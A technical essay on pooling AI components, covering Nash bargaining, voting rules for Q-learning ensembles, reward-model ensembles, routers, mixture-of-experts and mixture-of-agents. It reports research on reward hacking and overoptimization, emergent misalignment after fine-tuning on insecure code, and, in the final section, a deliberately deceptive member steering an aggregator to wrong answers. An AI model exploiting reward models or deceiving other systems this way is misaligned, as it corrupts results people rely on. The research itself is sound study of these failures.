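A weighted sum handles conflicting interests poorly. Suppose one member values only payment and the other only refusal, each at 1. If the first has the larger weight, the group always pays. If the weights are equal, every lottery between the two outcomes scores the same, so a fair coin flip ranks no higher than always refusing.

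### Multiplying utilities instead of probabilities

Nash bargaining does favour the fair coin. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups Nash bargaining with Kelly betting and other techniques that maximise the geometric average of something valuable, or equivalently its expected logarithm. In Kelly betting, a gambler stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run.

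Garrabrant's case for Nash bargaining begins with someone who doesn't know which member of the group they will be. Unlike the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, the Nash rule doesn't require that person to compare the members' utility scales.

If the group can give everyone a positive expected gain, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules also accept the lottery that Nash bargaining selects, once each member's utility is rescaled so that everyone's expected gain from that lottery is exactly 1. If some other lottery had a higher weighted average gain on this scale, mixing a little of it into the Nash lottery would raise the weighted sum of logarithms, because ln has a slope of 1 at 1. But the Nash lottery already maximizes that sum, so the utilitarian rule accepts it. The egalitarian rule does too, since nobody's gain can rise above 1 unless somebody else's falls below 1. The agreement is less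 impressive because the scale was chosen to produce it.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the components' probabilities for each outcome separately, whereas Nash bargaining multiplies the members' expected utilities, each calculated over an entire lottery.

The difference is clearest when each member values only its own action. If member i gets a utility of 1 from action i and 0 from every other action, with 0 as the zero point, its expected utility is pᵢ, the probability of action i. Nash bargaining then maximises Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ. This equals Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ − KL(w, p), which is largest when p equals w, so each action's probability is its member's weight. This rule is random dictatorship, which Lee and colleagues reject under the name of linear pooling.

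Suppose one member values only payment and has a weight of 0.7, while another values only refusal and has a weight of 0.3. Nash bargaining between them results in payment 70% of the time. If each member's policy gives its preferred action a probability of 99%, the logarithmic pool of the two policies results in payment 86% of the time.

Random dictatorship looks good under Nash bargaining and bad under the welfare gap, largely because the two theories use different baselines. A 30% chance of control is a gain compared with a breakdown of talks that leaves both members with nothing, which is the baseline in Nash bargaining, but a large loss compared with complete control, which is the baseline for the welfare gap. The bargaining baseline is more natural for parties to a real conflict, since few of them could gain complete control by walking away. For a developer deciding whether to replace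 one working model with an ensemble, the relevant baseline is that model acting alone.

### The dispute over independence

Nash bargaining violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing the same chance of a third option into two lotteries should not change which of them an agent prefers. With equal weights, "always pay" and "always refuse" both have a Nash product of 0, so the group is indifferent between them. If each is mixed half and half with "always pay", the first is unchanged, but the second becomes a fair coin flip between paying and refusing, with a product of ½ × ½ = ¼. The group now strictly prefers the coin flip.

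The usual objection is that such a group can be exploited. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the standard argument, in which anyone who notices an agent violating the axioms can use the violation to drain its money, and identifies independence as the most important of them. Suppose the group tosses its fair coin and the result is "refuse". By the group's own rule, refusing for certain scores 0 and another toss scores ¼, so it would pay a small fee to toss again. It would do the same after each later toss.

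Garrabrant accepts the violation and rejects independence in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, a later essay in the same sequence. He notes that his kind of agent sometimes strictly prefers a lottery to each of its possible results, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. He replies to the objection by arguing that members who agreed on a fair procedure should be able to hold one another to it. The member who loses the toss has already had its half chance, so the group has no reason to start again. This stops the repeated fees, but requires the group to remember the agreement and any past tosses.

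Independence has had critics for much longer. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the standard objection is that the axiom conflicts with some preferences that seem rational. In Maurice Allais's example, many people choose a certain million over a gamble with a good chance of more and a small chance of nothing, but reverse their choice when both prizes become unlikely. This weakens the case for the axiom, but the example concerns one person's attitude to risk, so it doesn't show that a group should toss coins.

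The conflict with Harsanyi also arises only when the options change. For any fixed set of options, the rescaling argument shows that the Nash lottery maximises some weighted sum of utilities. But Nash bargaining routinely changes the weights as the options change, whereas Harsanyi's group must keep them fixed. If we regard the committee as a procedure for settling disputes, changing the weights is acceptable. It is a problem only if we want the committee to count as a single rational agent.

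Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the log-score theory, does want that. His earlier *Coalitional agency* proposes that an agent's goals behave like subagents that bargain with one another, and he credits Garrabrant's arguments as a significant influence. He assumes that the subagents understand their situation well enough to protect their interests, that the agent has a further goal of making its goals more systematic, and that outside incentives affect the bargaining without dominating it.

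Ngo calls the idea speculative and raises objections to each assumption. Small subagents may understand nothing about their situation. Training changes a neural network without its consent, although he thinks advanced systems may find ways to influence it. He sees no obvious way for subagents to make their agreements binding, since a later version of an agent may have good reasons to break a promise made by an earlier, less capable one. He hopes an agent that wants its future self to keep its commitments will have a reason to keep those of its past self.

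An ordinary ensemble doesn't depend on its components accepting the result of a random draw. The developer sets the weights, the software draws the random number, and the components have no way to trigger another draw.

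## How should an ensemble of reinforcement-learning agents choose an action?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over many steps. Each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, so an ensemble of agents has to choose a whole sequence of actions. Most ensembles choose one action at a time, using their members' Q-values.

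The Q-value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the total reward that the agent expects if it takes a now and then continues with its policy. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if it comes two steps later. In Q-learning, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′ moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards

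r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. A single agent can then take the action with the highest Q-value.

### The rules and their voting counterparts

An ensemble of k members has k estimates for every action. Suppose the first two of three members value actions a, b and c at (4, 3, 0), and the third values them at (0, 3, 10). The table gives seven ways to pool these estimates, where Zᵢ is member i's softmax denominator.

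| Rule | Score of action a in state s | Choice in the example | Voting counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Number of members whose highest Q-value is for a | a | Plurality |
| Rank voting | Σ (number of actions that member i ranks below a) | a | Borda |
| Averaging | (1/k) Σ Qᵢ(s, a) | c | Cardinal: sum of utilities |
| Boltzmann addition | (1/k) Σ exp(Qᵢ(s, a))/Zᵢ | a 48%, b 18%, c 34% | Cardinal: sum of probabilities |
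| Boltzmann multiplication | Π exp(Qᵢ(s, a))/Zᵢ, rescaled | a 9%, b 24%, c 67% | Ranks actions as averaging does |
| One member per episode | Qⱼ(s, a), with j drawn at the start | a two times in three, otherwise c | Lottery |
| Worst case | minᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) | b | Egalitarian rule |

Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, treat ensemble members as voters and actions as candidates, and prove that ensemble methods correspond to plurality, Borda, cardinal and lottery voting. They define the cardinal rule as a sum of utilities but call it "Majority Judgment", a name usually given to a voting method that compares median grades. Their lottery rule keeps the same member for an entire episode (one run of the task from start to finish), whereas ordinary lottery voting draws a new voter at every election.

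Their mapping covers neither the worst-case rule nor Boltzmann multiplication. Boltzmann multiplication multiplies the members' softmax probabilities, which gives exp(Q₁ + … + Qₖ)/(Z₁ · … · Zₖ). The denominator is the same for every action, so the product ranks actions exactly as the average Q-value does. In the terms used for predictors, Boltzmann addition is the linear pool of the members' softmax policies, and Boltzmann multiplication is the logarithmic pool without the division by k.

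The average picks c because member 3 values it at 10. If we halve all of member 3's values, its preferences stay the same, but the averages for a, b and c change from 2.67, 3 and 3.33 to 2.67, 2.5 and 1.67. The ensemble now picks a, and c drops from first place to last. Averaging therefore makes sense only if the members measure reward on a common scale. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for networks of agents that train against one another. Doubling an agent's rewards doubles its contribution under a cardinal rule, while under an ordinal rule its contribution stays bounded. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) uses majority and rank voting partly to reduce this bias towards members with large values.

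Boltzmann addition also limits the damage one member can do, since one member in three can never supply more than a third of the total probability. Halving member 3's values moves a's share only from 48.1% to 48.3%. The worst-case rule still picks b after the halving, but it switches to a if we add 10 to each of member 3's values, because member 3 then never has the lowest estimate. Adding 10 doesn't change which action has the highest average, because it raises every action's average equally.

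When ensemble members learn the same task from the same rewards, their Q-values share a scale, and voting discards information about how much better one action is than another. Even so, *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* found that majority voting worked better than averaging Q-values on a benchmark task. A plausible reason is that Q-learning builds each round of estimates on the last, so errors can accumulate. If one network's estimates grow very large, they will dominate an average, whereas voting limits that network's influence to a single vote.

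### Exploring with a divided ensemble

The pooling rule also affects what the members learn, because they learn from the actions the ensemble takes. Chourasia and Singla tested this on grid-world puzzles in which the agent must, for example, find a key and unlock a door. The agent gets no reward until it succeeds, and then gets between 0.1 and 1 depending on its speed. Each ensemble had 10 members and trained for 2 million steps on each of 48 random maps.

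The experiments also included rules that elect several actions and then choose one of the winners at random. Under the bloc rule, each member votes for as many actions as will be elected, while under the single non-transferable vote it votes only for its favourite. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, a set of actions is rated by how highly each member ranks its favourite action in that set. The reported scores are the best smoothed reward during training, averaged over the maps.

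| Rule | Locked door | Six rooms | Key corridor | Obstructed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Rank voting | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Majority voting | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| One member per episode | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Bloc, several winners | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Borda, several winners | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Single non-transferable vote | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
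| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Chourasia and Singla link these results to proportional representation, the principle that a tenth of the voters should have about a tenth of the influence. If an ensemble of ten follows one member per episode, each member controls about a tenth of the episodes. A member with unusual estimates can then try its whole route, which matters when the only reward comes at the end. Chourasia and Singla suggest that this explains why Bootstrapped DQN, a deep-learning version of the same rule, explores well.

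Randomness alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Borda with several winners also chooses at random and still scored close to zero. But the single non-transferable vote did almost as well as Chamberlin–Courant without guaranteeing proportional representation, and Chourasia and Singla hand-tuned the rules that elect several winners. The experiment is better evidence for letting minority preferences sometimes decide the action than for proportionality. It also measures success during training, and there is much less reason to follow outliers once the ensemble has finished learning.

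Voting, averaging and the Boltzmann rules all remain in use. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025) lists them as the usual choices but criticizes them for treating every situation alike. It instead uses a language model to select and combine agents as conditions change.

### Voting on steps and voting on plans

Suppose a drone passes three sites in order and can stop at each to take photographs, but its battery allows only two stops. Before take-off, each of three ensemble members fixes a flight plan, where 1 means stop and 0 means fly on: (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If they vote site by site, every stop wins by two votes to one. The drone follows (1, 1, 1), which no member planned, and runs out of power, although all three members' plans were safe.

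The drone always gets home if it draws one ensemble member at take-off and follows that member's plan throughout. Drawing a new member at each site can keep it from getting home, because it then stops at each site with probability 2/3 and makes all three stops (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the time.

In the framework of Alamdari and colleagues, a policy's occupancy d(s, a) is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a. A member with reward function R has an expected return of Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a). Because this sum is linear in d, drawing a whole policy by lot gives every member the weighted average of the returns from the individual policies. Mixing action probabilities with fixed weights doesn't guarantee this, because it also changes which states the system reaches.

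A single policy can reproduce the random draw of a member by updating the members' weights as it acts. If the drone has already stopped twice, only the member with plan (1, 1, 0) can be in control, so that member's weight rises to 1 and the drone flies on.

Voting site by site is harmless, and even preferable, when the steps don't interact. Suppose the battery is unlimited and each member gains one point for every site the drone treats as that member planned. The vote gives every member two points. Drawing one member's plan at random gives each member three points one time in three and one point otherwise, an average of 1.67.

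Real Q-values depend on the current state, so members that can observe the battery would all vote to fly on after two stops. But each member's Q-values also assume that it will choose every later action itself, because the maximum in the Q-learning update runs over its own estimates. Suppose the drone can stay at home, which is worth 1 to each member, or fly to one of three sites, each worth 2 to a different member and nothing to the others. Ignoring discounting, all three members value flying at 2, so every rule in the table favours it. Once the drone is in the air, they disagree about where to go, and choosing a site at random gives each member an expected value of ⅔, less than the 1 from staying at home.

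Sampling one member's policy and following it throughout doesn't help here, because every member's policy is to fly. Members that share a reward function avoid the problem, since it favors the same destination for all of them. Members with different reward functions need a way to predict what the ensemble will do.

### Pooling agents with different rewards

Alamdari and colleagues solve this by having members compare whole joint policies. Each member values a policy by the return it would receive if the system followed that policy throughout, so a member values flying at 2 only if the policy goes to that member's site. Summing the returns would keep the drone at home, since staying totals 3 and flying totals 2. But sums depend on the scale of each member's rewards, so they use each member's ranking of the policies instead.

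Ranking every policy separately is impractical, because even with two actions and only 20 states there are more than a million deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. Policies can instead be ranked by volume, since the possible occupancies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A member's ranking of a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume that the member rates no better than that policy. The policy's Borda score is the sum of these fractions over the members.

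A fairer rule, which Alamdari and colleagues call max-quantile fairness, maximises the lowest fraction among the members. They prove that some policy always gives every member a fraction of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many members there are and however much their rewards conflict. The policy at the solid's centre of mass achieves this, because each member's reward defines a flat cut through that point, and by a known inequality any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

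For a single state with three actions, each ranked best by a different member, the highest fraction of policies that can be beaten for every member at once is (2/3)², or 44%. Beating 37% of all policies is a weak guarantee when most policies are poor, so the paper's algorithm searches for the highest fraction that every member can have at once.

Plurality voting works badly when members vote on whole policies, because each member votes only for policies that are exactly optimal for it. Finding even an approximate winner is computationally hard. In the experiments, the winning policy served one member and almost none of the others.

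Those experiments simulated a system that could inspect five warehouses, one at a time. In one version, each of five members had a reward that depended on a different warehouse. The Gini index, which is 0 when all members have equal returns, was 0.44 under the utilitarian rule, 0.29 under the egalitarian rule, and 0.02 under both Borda and max-quantile. The geometric mean of the members' returns was 0.05 under the utilitarian rule, 0.22 under the egalitarian rule, and 0.54 under both Borda and max-quantile.

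The set-up favoured rankings because the researchers gave members' penalties random scales, then measured the outcomes after rescaling each member's returns to run from 0 to 1. They did not include a utilitarian rule that used the rescaled returns, which might have done much better.

Rescaling involves a choice too. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' weights on different criteria and notes that this requires a common normalisation. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria, and another cares about both equally. If each person's squared weights must sum to 1, the second stakeholder has weights of 0.71 and 0.71, and the average weight on the first criterion is 2.4 times that on the second. If the weights themselves must sum to 1, it is 3 times as large.

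Summing becomes even harder when members discount the future differently. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers this case, adding up the principals' payoffs with each discounted at that principal's own rate. If one member's discount factor is 0.9 and another's is 0.5, equal rewards count equally now, but five steps later the patient member's reward counts about 19 times as much. The best joint action can therefore depend on how much time has passed, even if nothing else has changed.

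Maximising the members' total utility can also leave a coalition dissatisfied. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested this on a toy tree of 81 possible texts. As the members' views became more polarised, the text with the highest total utility became easier for a coalition to block. When Nash bargaining was used to choose a lottery over texts instead, there was still no coalition that could block it.

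### Pessimistic ensembles

If the members are all estimating the same quantity, the worst-case rule guards against error rather than ensuring fairness. Q-learning needs this precaution because it takes a maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5. Van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* that these overestimates can make Q-learning perform poorly. His remedy combines two estimators and sometimes underestimates instead, and taking the minimum over an ensemble is even more cautious.

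A similar problem arises when developers fine-tune a language model with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and past some point true quality falls while predicted reward keeps rising. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the predictions of several reward models, which were the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance. In the example with actions a, b and c, the variances are 3.6, 0 and 22.2, so any λ above 0.015 moves the choice from c to b.

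Each ensemble contained five small reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment, and the researchers corrupted a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they generated up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest pooled score, all three rules improved quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The average eventually overoptimised, but the minimum and the variance rule did not. With reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to avoid overoptimising, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

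The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula for the pooled reward:

R = −β · ln((1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β)).

The formula gives the lowest value that an adversary can produce by reweighting the members, where the value is the expected reward plus β times the KL divergence from equal weights. It approaches the average as β grows and the minimum as β falls to 0. In the example, it still picks c when β is 100 but picks b when β is 1. The variance rule approximates this formula with λ equal to 1/(2β), and it can be far too pessimistic. When β is 1, it values c at −7.8, although no member's estimate is below 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, even though they calculate that a variance estimate from five members has a typical error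 of 71%.

The pessimistic formula is also related to the pools used for predictors. If β is also the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(R/β). When R is the average of the members' rewards, this factor is the geometric mean of the members' factors, and the policy is the logarithmic pool of the policies that the separate reward models would have produced. The pessimistic formula uses the harmonic mean instead, which is a power mean closer to the minimum.

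Taking the minimum score across an ensemble makes sense only if the members' scores share a zero point. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of a model's scores leaves every comparison unchanged. The same problem arises in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), where policies are trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper recovers an implied reward from each policy by comparing it with the reference model, subtracts that policy's average reward for the same prompt on data outside its training sample, and takes the lowest result across the policies.

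Recent evidence for the minimum is weaker than the 2023 results. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had five judges choose among 32 answers from a small language model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 problems. The minimum selected a correct answer 13 times, the plain average 12 times, and the best single judge 9 times. No rule was clearly better than the average. The small sample can't rule out a useful difference, and choosing among 32 answers puts far less pressure on the judges than choosing among 12,500. But the study gives developers little reason to prefer the minimum when they choose among so few answers.

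*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that using a stronger penalty to keep a policy near its reference model while it learns from a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking once it starts learning from new attempts. This is a different kind of pessimism from taking a minimum over ensemble members, so the result doesn't directly apply to that method, but it counts against assuming that more pessimism is always safer.

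Neither the minimum nor the variance rule can correct an error that all the members share. If five judges each add two points to any long answer, their average and their minimum both rise by two points, and their disagreement doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab prove that we cannot detect such an error from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same if long answers really were two points better. Detecting it requires outside evidence of quality, such as the known solutions to the mathematics problems.

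## What changes when a router picks one component for each input?

An ensemble runs every member on every input, whereas a router saves computation by choosing which components to run. Some routers send a whole request to one of several complete models, while others work inside a single network and choose among small subnetworks, called experts, for every token. A mixture-of-agents is a looser arrangement in which several models draft answers and another model, the aggregator, writes the final reply from their drafts.

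### Sending a whole request to one model

A router, which may be a small classifier or another language model, gives each of several models a score for the incoming request. The system then runs only the model with the highest score, and that model writes the entire reply.

When a router picks one model for each request, that model is the dictator for that request. Over many requests, each model is dictator for one class of inputs, and the router sets the boundaries between the classes. Suppose half of the shop's refund requests are about coats and half are about shoes. Model A refunds every coat and no shoes, while model B does the reverse. Each model alone refunds half of the requests, and so does a random dictatorship of the two, on average. But a router that sends coats to A and shoes to B refunds every request, and one that does the opposite refunds none. The shop would therefore learn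 very little about its future refund rate from testing the two models separately. Whoever trains the router has most of the control over which requests are refunded.

### Coherent models, incoherent probabilities

A router can also divide one problem between several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, ICML workshops, 2026) examines what happens to probabilities when a single model answers each question. In one test, four models each estimated the chance that the largest American AI start-up to go public in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but each model was given only its own question, and the four probabilities added up to 2.50. A system that bought a bet on every sector at those prices would pay $2.50 and get back exactly $1.

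In the terms used for ensembles, this system is a linear pool that puts all its weight on the owner of each question, so the weights change from question to question. A linear pool with fixed weights is coherent if its members are, because an average of probability distributions is also a probability distribution. Changing the weights between questions removes that guarantee. Kotawala proves that coherent owners guarantee a coherent system only when no logical constraint connects questions with different owners. Averaging all the models' answers to every question would restore the guarantee, but with four models it would take four times as many calls.

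Kotawala measured the problem in 1,876 trials. Each trial randomly divided a group of logically linked questions among four models. Kotawala had first corrected each model's answers to the whole group to make them coherent, so any incoherence came from combining answers from different models. Incoherence appeared in 94% of the trials where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, 66% of those where one question was the negation of the other, 43% of those with questions linked by "or", and 33% of those with questions linked by "and".

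Stronger models reduced the size of the errors more than their frequency. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was incoherent in 97.8% of the trials where exactly one outcome had to happen, although the average error fell by 39%. Incoherence rates count even tiny errors. Kotawala measures an error's size as the straight-line distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, which is about 0.75 in the start-up example. For the stronger panel, this distance exceeded 0.05 in 43% of trials. Differences between models cause only part of the error. When four separate runs of one model each answered some of the questions, between 22% and 60% of the error remained.

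Asking another language model to reconcile the answers helped on average, but made 7 groups out of 100 worse. A simple geometric correction removes the error. In the start-up example, it subtracts 0.375 from each of the four probabilities, so that they sum to 1. But the software needs a list of the constraints, and a system that divides up a problem in free text may never produce one. The harm from leaving the error in place also depends on how the system uses the probabilities. Correcting them improved the average log-payoff by 0.115 nats per bet for a bettor who staked money in proportion to the raw probabilities, but by only 0.006 for bettors whose own rules already made the probabilities coherent.

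### Experts inside one network

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses parts of a network instead of whole models. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update to that token's vector, a list of numbers. In an ordinary (dense) model, one feed-forward network in each layer computes part of the update for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many parallel ones, called experts, and the router picks only a few of them to run for each token.

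Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard layer as follows. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to give each expert i a score hᵢ(x), and softmax turns the scores into gate values:

gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x)).

The layer then keeps the set T of the k experts with the highest gate values, runs only those, and adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x), weighted by the gates:

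y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts in T.

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their gate values are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer runs the first two experts and weights them by 0.64 and 0.24. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the sparsely gated version of the layer, the router instead adds random noise to the scores, replaces all but the top k with minus infinity, and only then applies softmax. Without the noise, the weights in the example become 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to one.

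Developers usually train the router and the experts together. Without a penalty for uneven use, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, so developers usually add one.

Selection is hard, meaning that an expert outside the top k has no influence on that token in that layer. The layer then takes a weighted sum of the selected experts' activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer), not of their policies. Suppose two equally weighted experts set one feature to +2 and −2. A later layer gives "refer to a manager" a logit equal to the feature's absolute value, and gives the only alternative, "refuse", a logit of 0. With either expert alone, the model would refer the request 88% of the time. Averaging the activations sets the feature to 0, so the model refers it only half the time. A linear or logarithmic pool of the two policies would have kept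 the 88%, because both preserve unanimity.

If only a linear map to the logits came after an expert layer, averaging activations would average the logits, giving a logarithmic pool. But real models have more nonlinear layers after most expert layers, and even after the last one they normalise the vector before computing the logits.

### Do experts have tendencies of their own?

Each component of an ensemble is a complete model that a developer can test separately. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model outputs a vector that means nothing without the rest of the network, and it is trained jointly with the other experts on a single objective. It therefore has no policy of its own from which to infer a reward or preferences. It could still have a tendency in a weaker sense, if adding or removing it reliably pushed the whole model towards some kind of behaviour. Whether it does depends on what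 experts specialise in.

There is little evidence that experts divide neatly into subjects such as medicine and law, as their name suggests. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They first tested 12 models on 58 concepts and found that a single neuron in an expert usually detected a concept better than a single neuron in a dense model. They then had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text on which each was most active, and checked the descriptions on new text.

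Lasy and colleagues found less orderly specialization. For each expert, they identified the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped those features by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent subject, all 20 would fall into a single group. On average they fell into about 11 in both models tested, while random assignment would have produced about 17. The count depends on how finely the researchers divide the meanings (they used about 50 groups), but the features of an expert that mostly closes brackets should have fallen into far fewer groups. The two studies may be measuring different things. Lasy and colleagues predict which tokens reach an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues look for the text on which its output matters most, and an expert can receive many tokens without contributing much to them.

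Other work suggests that the expert is the wrong unit of analysis. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that the same tokens activate different neurons in different kinds of text, often within experts that serve several subjects. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens were common enough for this comparison, so it covers a small part of the models' behaviour. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) identifies a "standing committee" of experts that rank among the most heavily used in more than 80% of the subject areas tested.

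None of these findings shows that an expert has anything like a preference between paying and refusing. Skill at closing brackets, for example, is useful whatever the model is writing. But some tendencies that matter for safety may be more localised, and in some models, refusing harmful requests depends heavily on a few experts.

### Sparsity and emergent misalignment

If different experts handled different subjects, training on one subject might do less damage to a model's behaviour on others. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, would mostly change the experts that process code and leave those that process ordinary conversation alone. Sparse models, which run only a small fraction of their experts for each token, would then be less prone to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

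Two studies point that way. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* fine-tuned three models on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, and found less misalignment in the sparser ones. But the three models also differ in size, developer and training data, so something other than sparsity could easily explain the result.

The other study, *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned* (Yan, Xu and He, 2025), compared three dense models with mixture-of-experts models from the same families, using 300 malicious requests. The mixture-of-experts models gave a smaller share of harmful responses in every family: 7% against 11% for Qwen, 35% against 76% for Mistral's models, and 10% against 18% for Phi. The researchers point out that the comparison was not controlled. They also fine-tuned six models on harmless mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on the GSM8K problem set raised the harmful rate by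 an average of 8.6 percentage points in the dense models and 5.4 in the mixture-of-experts models, but the largest rise, 14.2 points, was in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model.

Yan and colleagues suggest that these models keep reasoning and refusal in separate experts. In 83% of the layers of one Qwen model, the neurons most often active on mathematics problems did not overlap with those most often active on malicious requests, while every layer of a small dense model had some overlap. But a network with many more neurons will show less overlap by chance when researchers compare only the 100 most active. The standing committee also counts against this separation, since fine-tuning on code would change experts that the model also uses for conversation.

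Sparsity alone does not prevent emergent misalignment in larger models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, showed emergent misalignment in both of two training runs, and both are mixture-of-experts models. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. They had no dense open model of comparable size, so we can't tell from the study whether such a model would have done worse.

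### Drafts and a written synthesis

In a mixture-of-agents, every drafting model answers the user's request. A second layer of models may then read the request and all the first drafts and write improved ones. Finally, an aggregator model reads the request and the latest drafts and writes the reply. A system with two layers of three drafting models each and one aggregator is called a 3-3-1 system.

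The aggregator uses no formula to turn the drafts into a reply, only what it has learned to do with other models' text. It may copy one draft, follow the majority, or write something that appears in none of them, and this may vary from request to request. Calling the method a vote or an average would therefore be misleading.

Combining models can work well. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) combined six open models and reported a score of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 51.3% for one of the strongest members alone. In this test, a language model judges how often a system's answers are better than reference answers, with a correction for length.

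Much of the gain may come from having several drafts, whichever models write them. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt a two-layer version with the same six models, and this version scored 59.1%. Replacing the six drafts with six samples from the best model raised the score to 65.7%. The other five models had scored between 25% and 44% individually, so including them lowered the quality of the drafts. Across about 70 mixtures on each of three other tests, both the accuracy and the diversity of the drafts correlated with better results, but accuracy had the larger effect.

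Mixing did help slightly when the members had different strengths. Li and colleagues pooled three tests (general knowledge, code and mathematics) and used a different specialist for each. The best mixture got 60.0% right, against 59.7% for repeated samples from the best all-round model. Routing looks stronger than either, since a router that sent every question to the right specialist would average 61.7% with a single answer per question, without drafts or an aggregator. Recognising which test a question came from is easy when one consists of Python functions and another of competition mathematics, but choosing a specialist would be harder with ordinary requests.

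### One deceptive member

A system that relies on written arguments can be misled by bad ones. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested how much damage a single deceptive member can do to a 3-3-1 system, using 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The drafting models could read the passage and wrote arguments without naming the answer, while the aggregator saw only the arguments. Honest members were told the correct answer in advance, so the experiment measures how well the system preserves that answer through pooling and is a poor test of how well the models read.

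Accuracy fell most when each drafting model was given only part of the passage. With Mixtral as the aggregator, a system with only honest members was right 92.8% of the time. One deceptive member in the second layer reduced this to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% the aggregator scored on its own. Removing that member's argument, along with its share of the passage, raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, so lost information explains very little of the drop.

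When every drafting model saw the whole passage, the harm was smaller and depended on the aggregator.

| Aggregator | All members honest | One deceptive member |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 99.0% | 91.8% |

In this version, the other two members of the second layer were honest and had the right answer, so a majority vote among the three would have been correct every time. The errors occur because an aggregator weighs the members' arguments instead, and it can choose one persuasive argument over two honest ones.

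On AlpacaEval 2.0, where there is no single correct answer to vote on, a deceptive member cut the score from 49.2% to 37.9%, slightly below the 38.1% the aggregator model scores alone. Larger aggregators were no more resistant on this test. The researchers made the members deceptive on purpose, so these figures don't show how likely a developer is to include one by accident.

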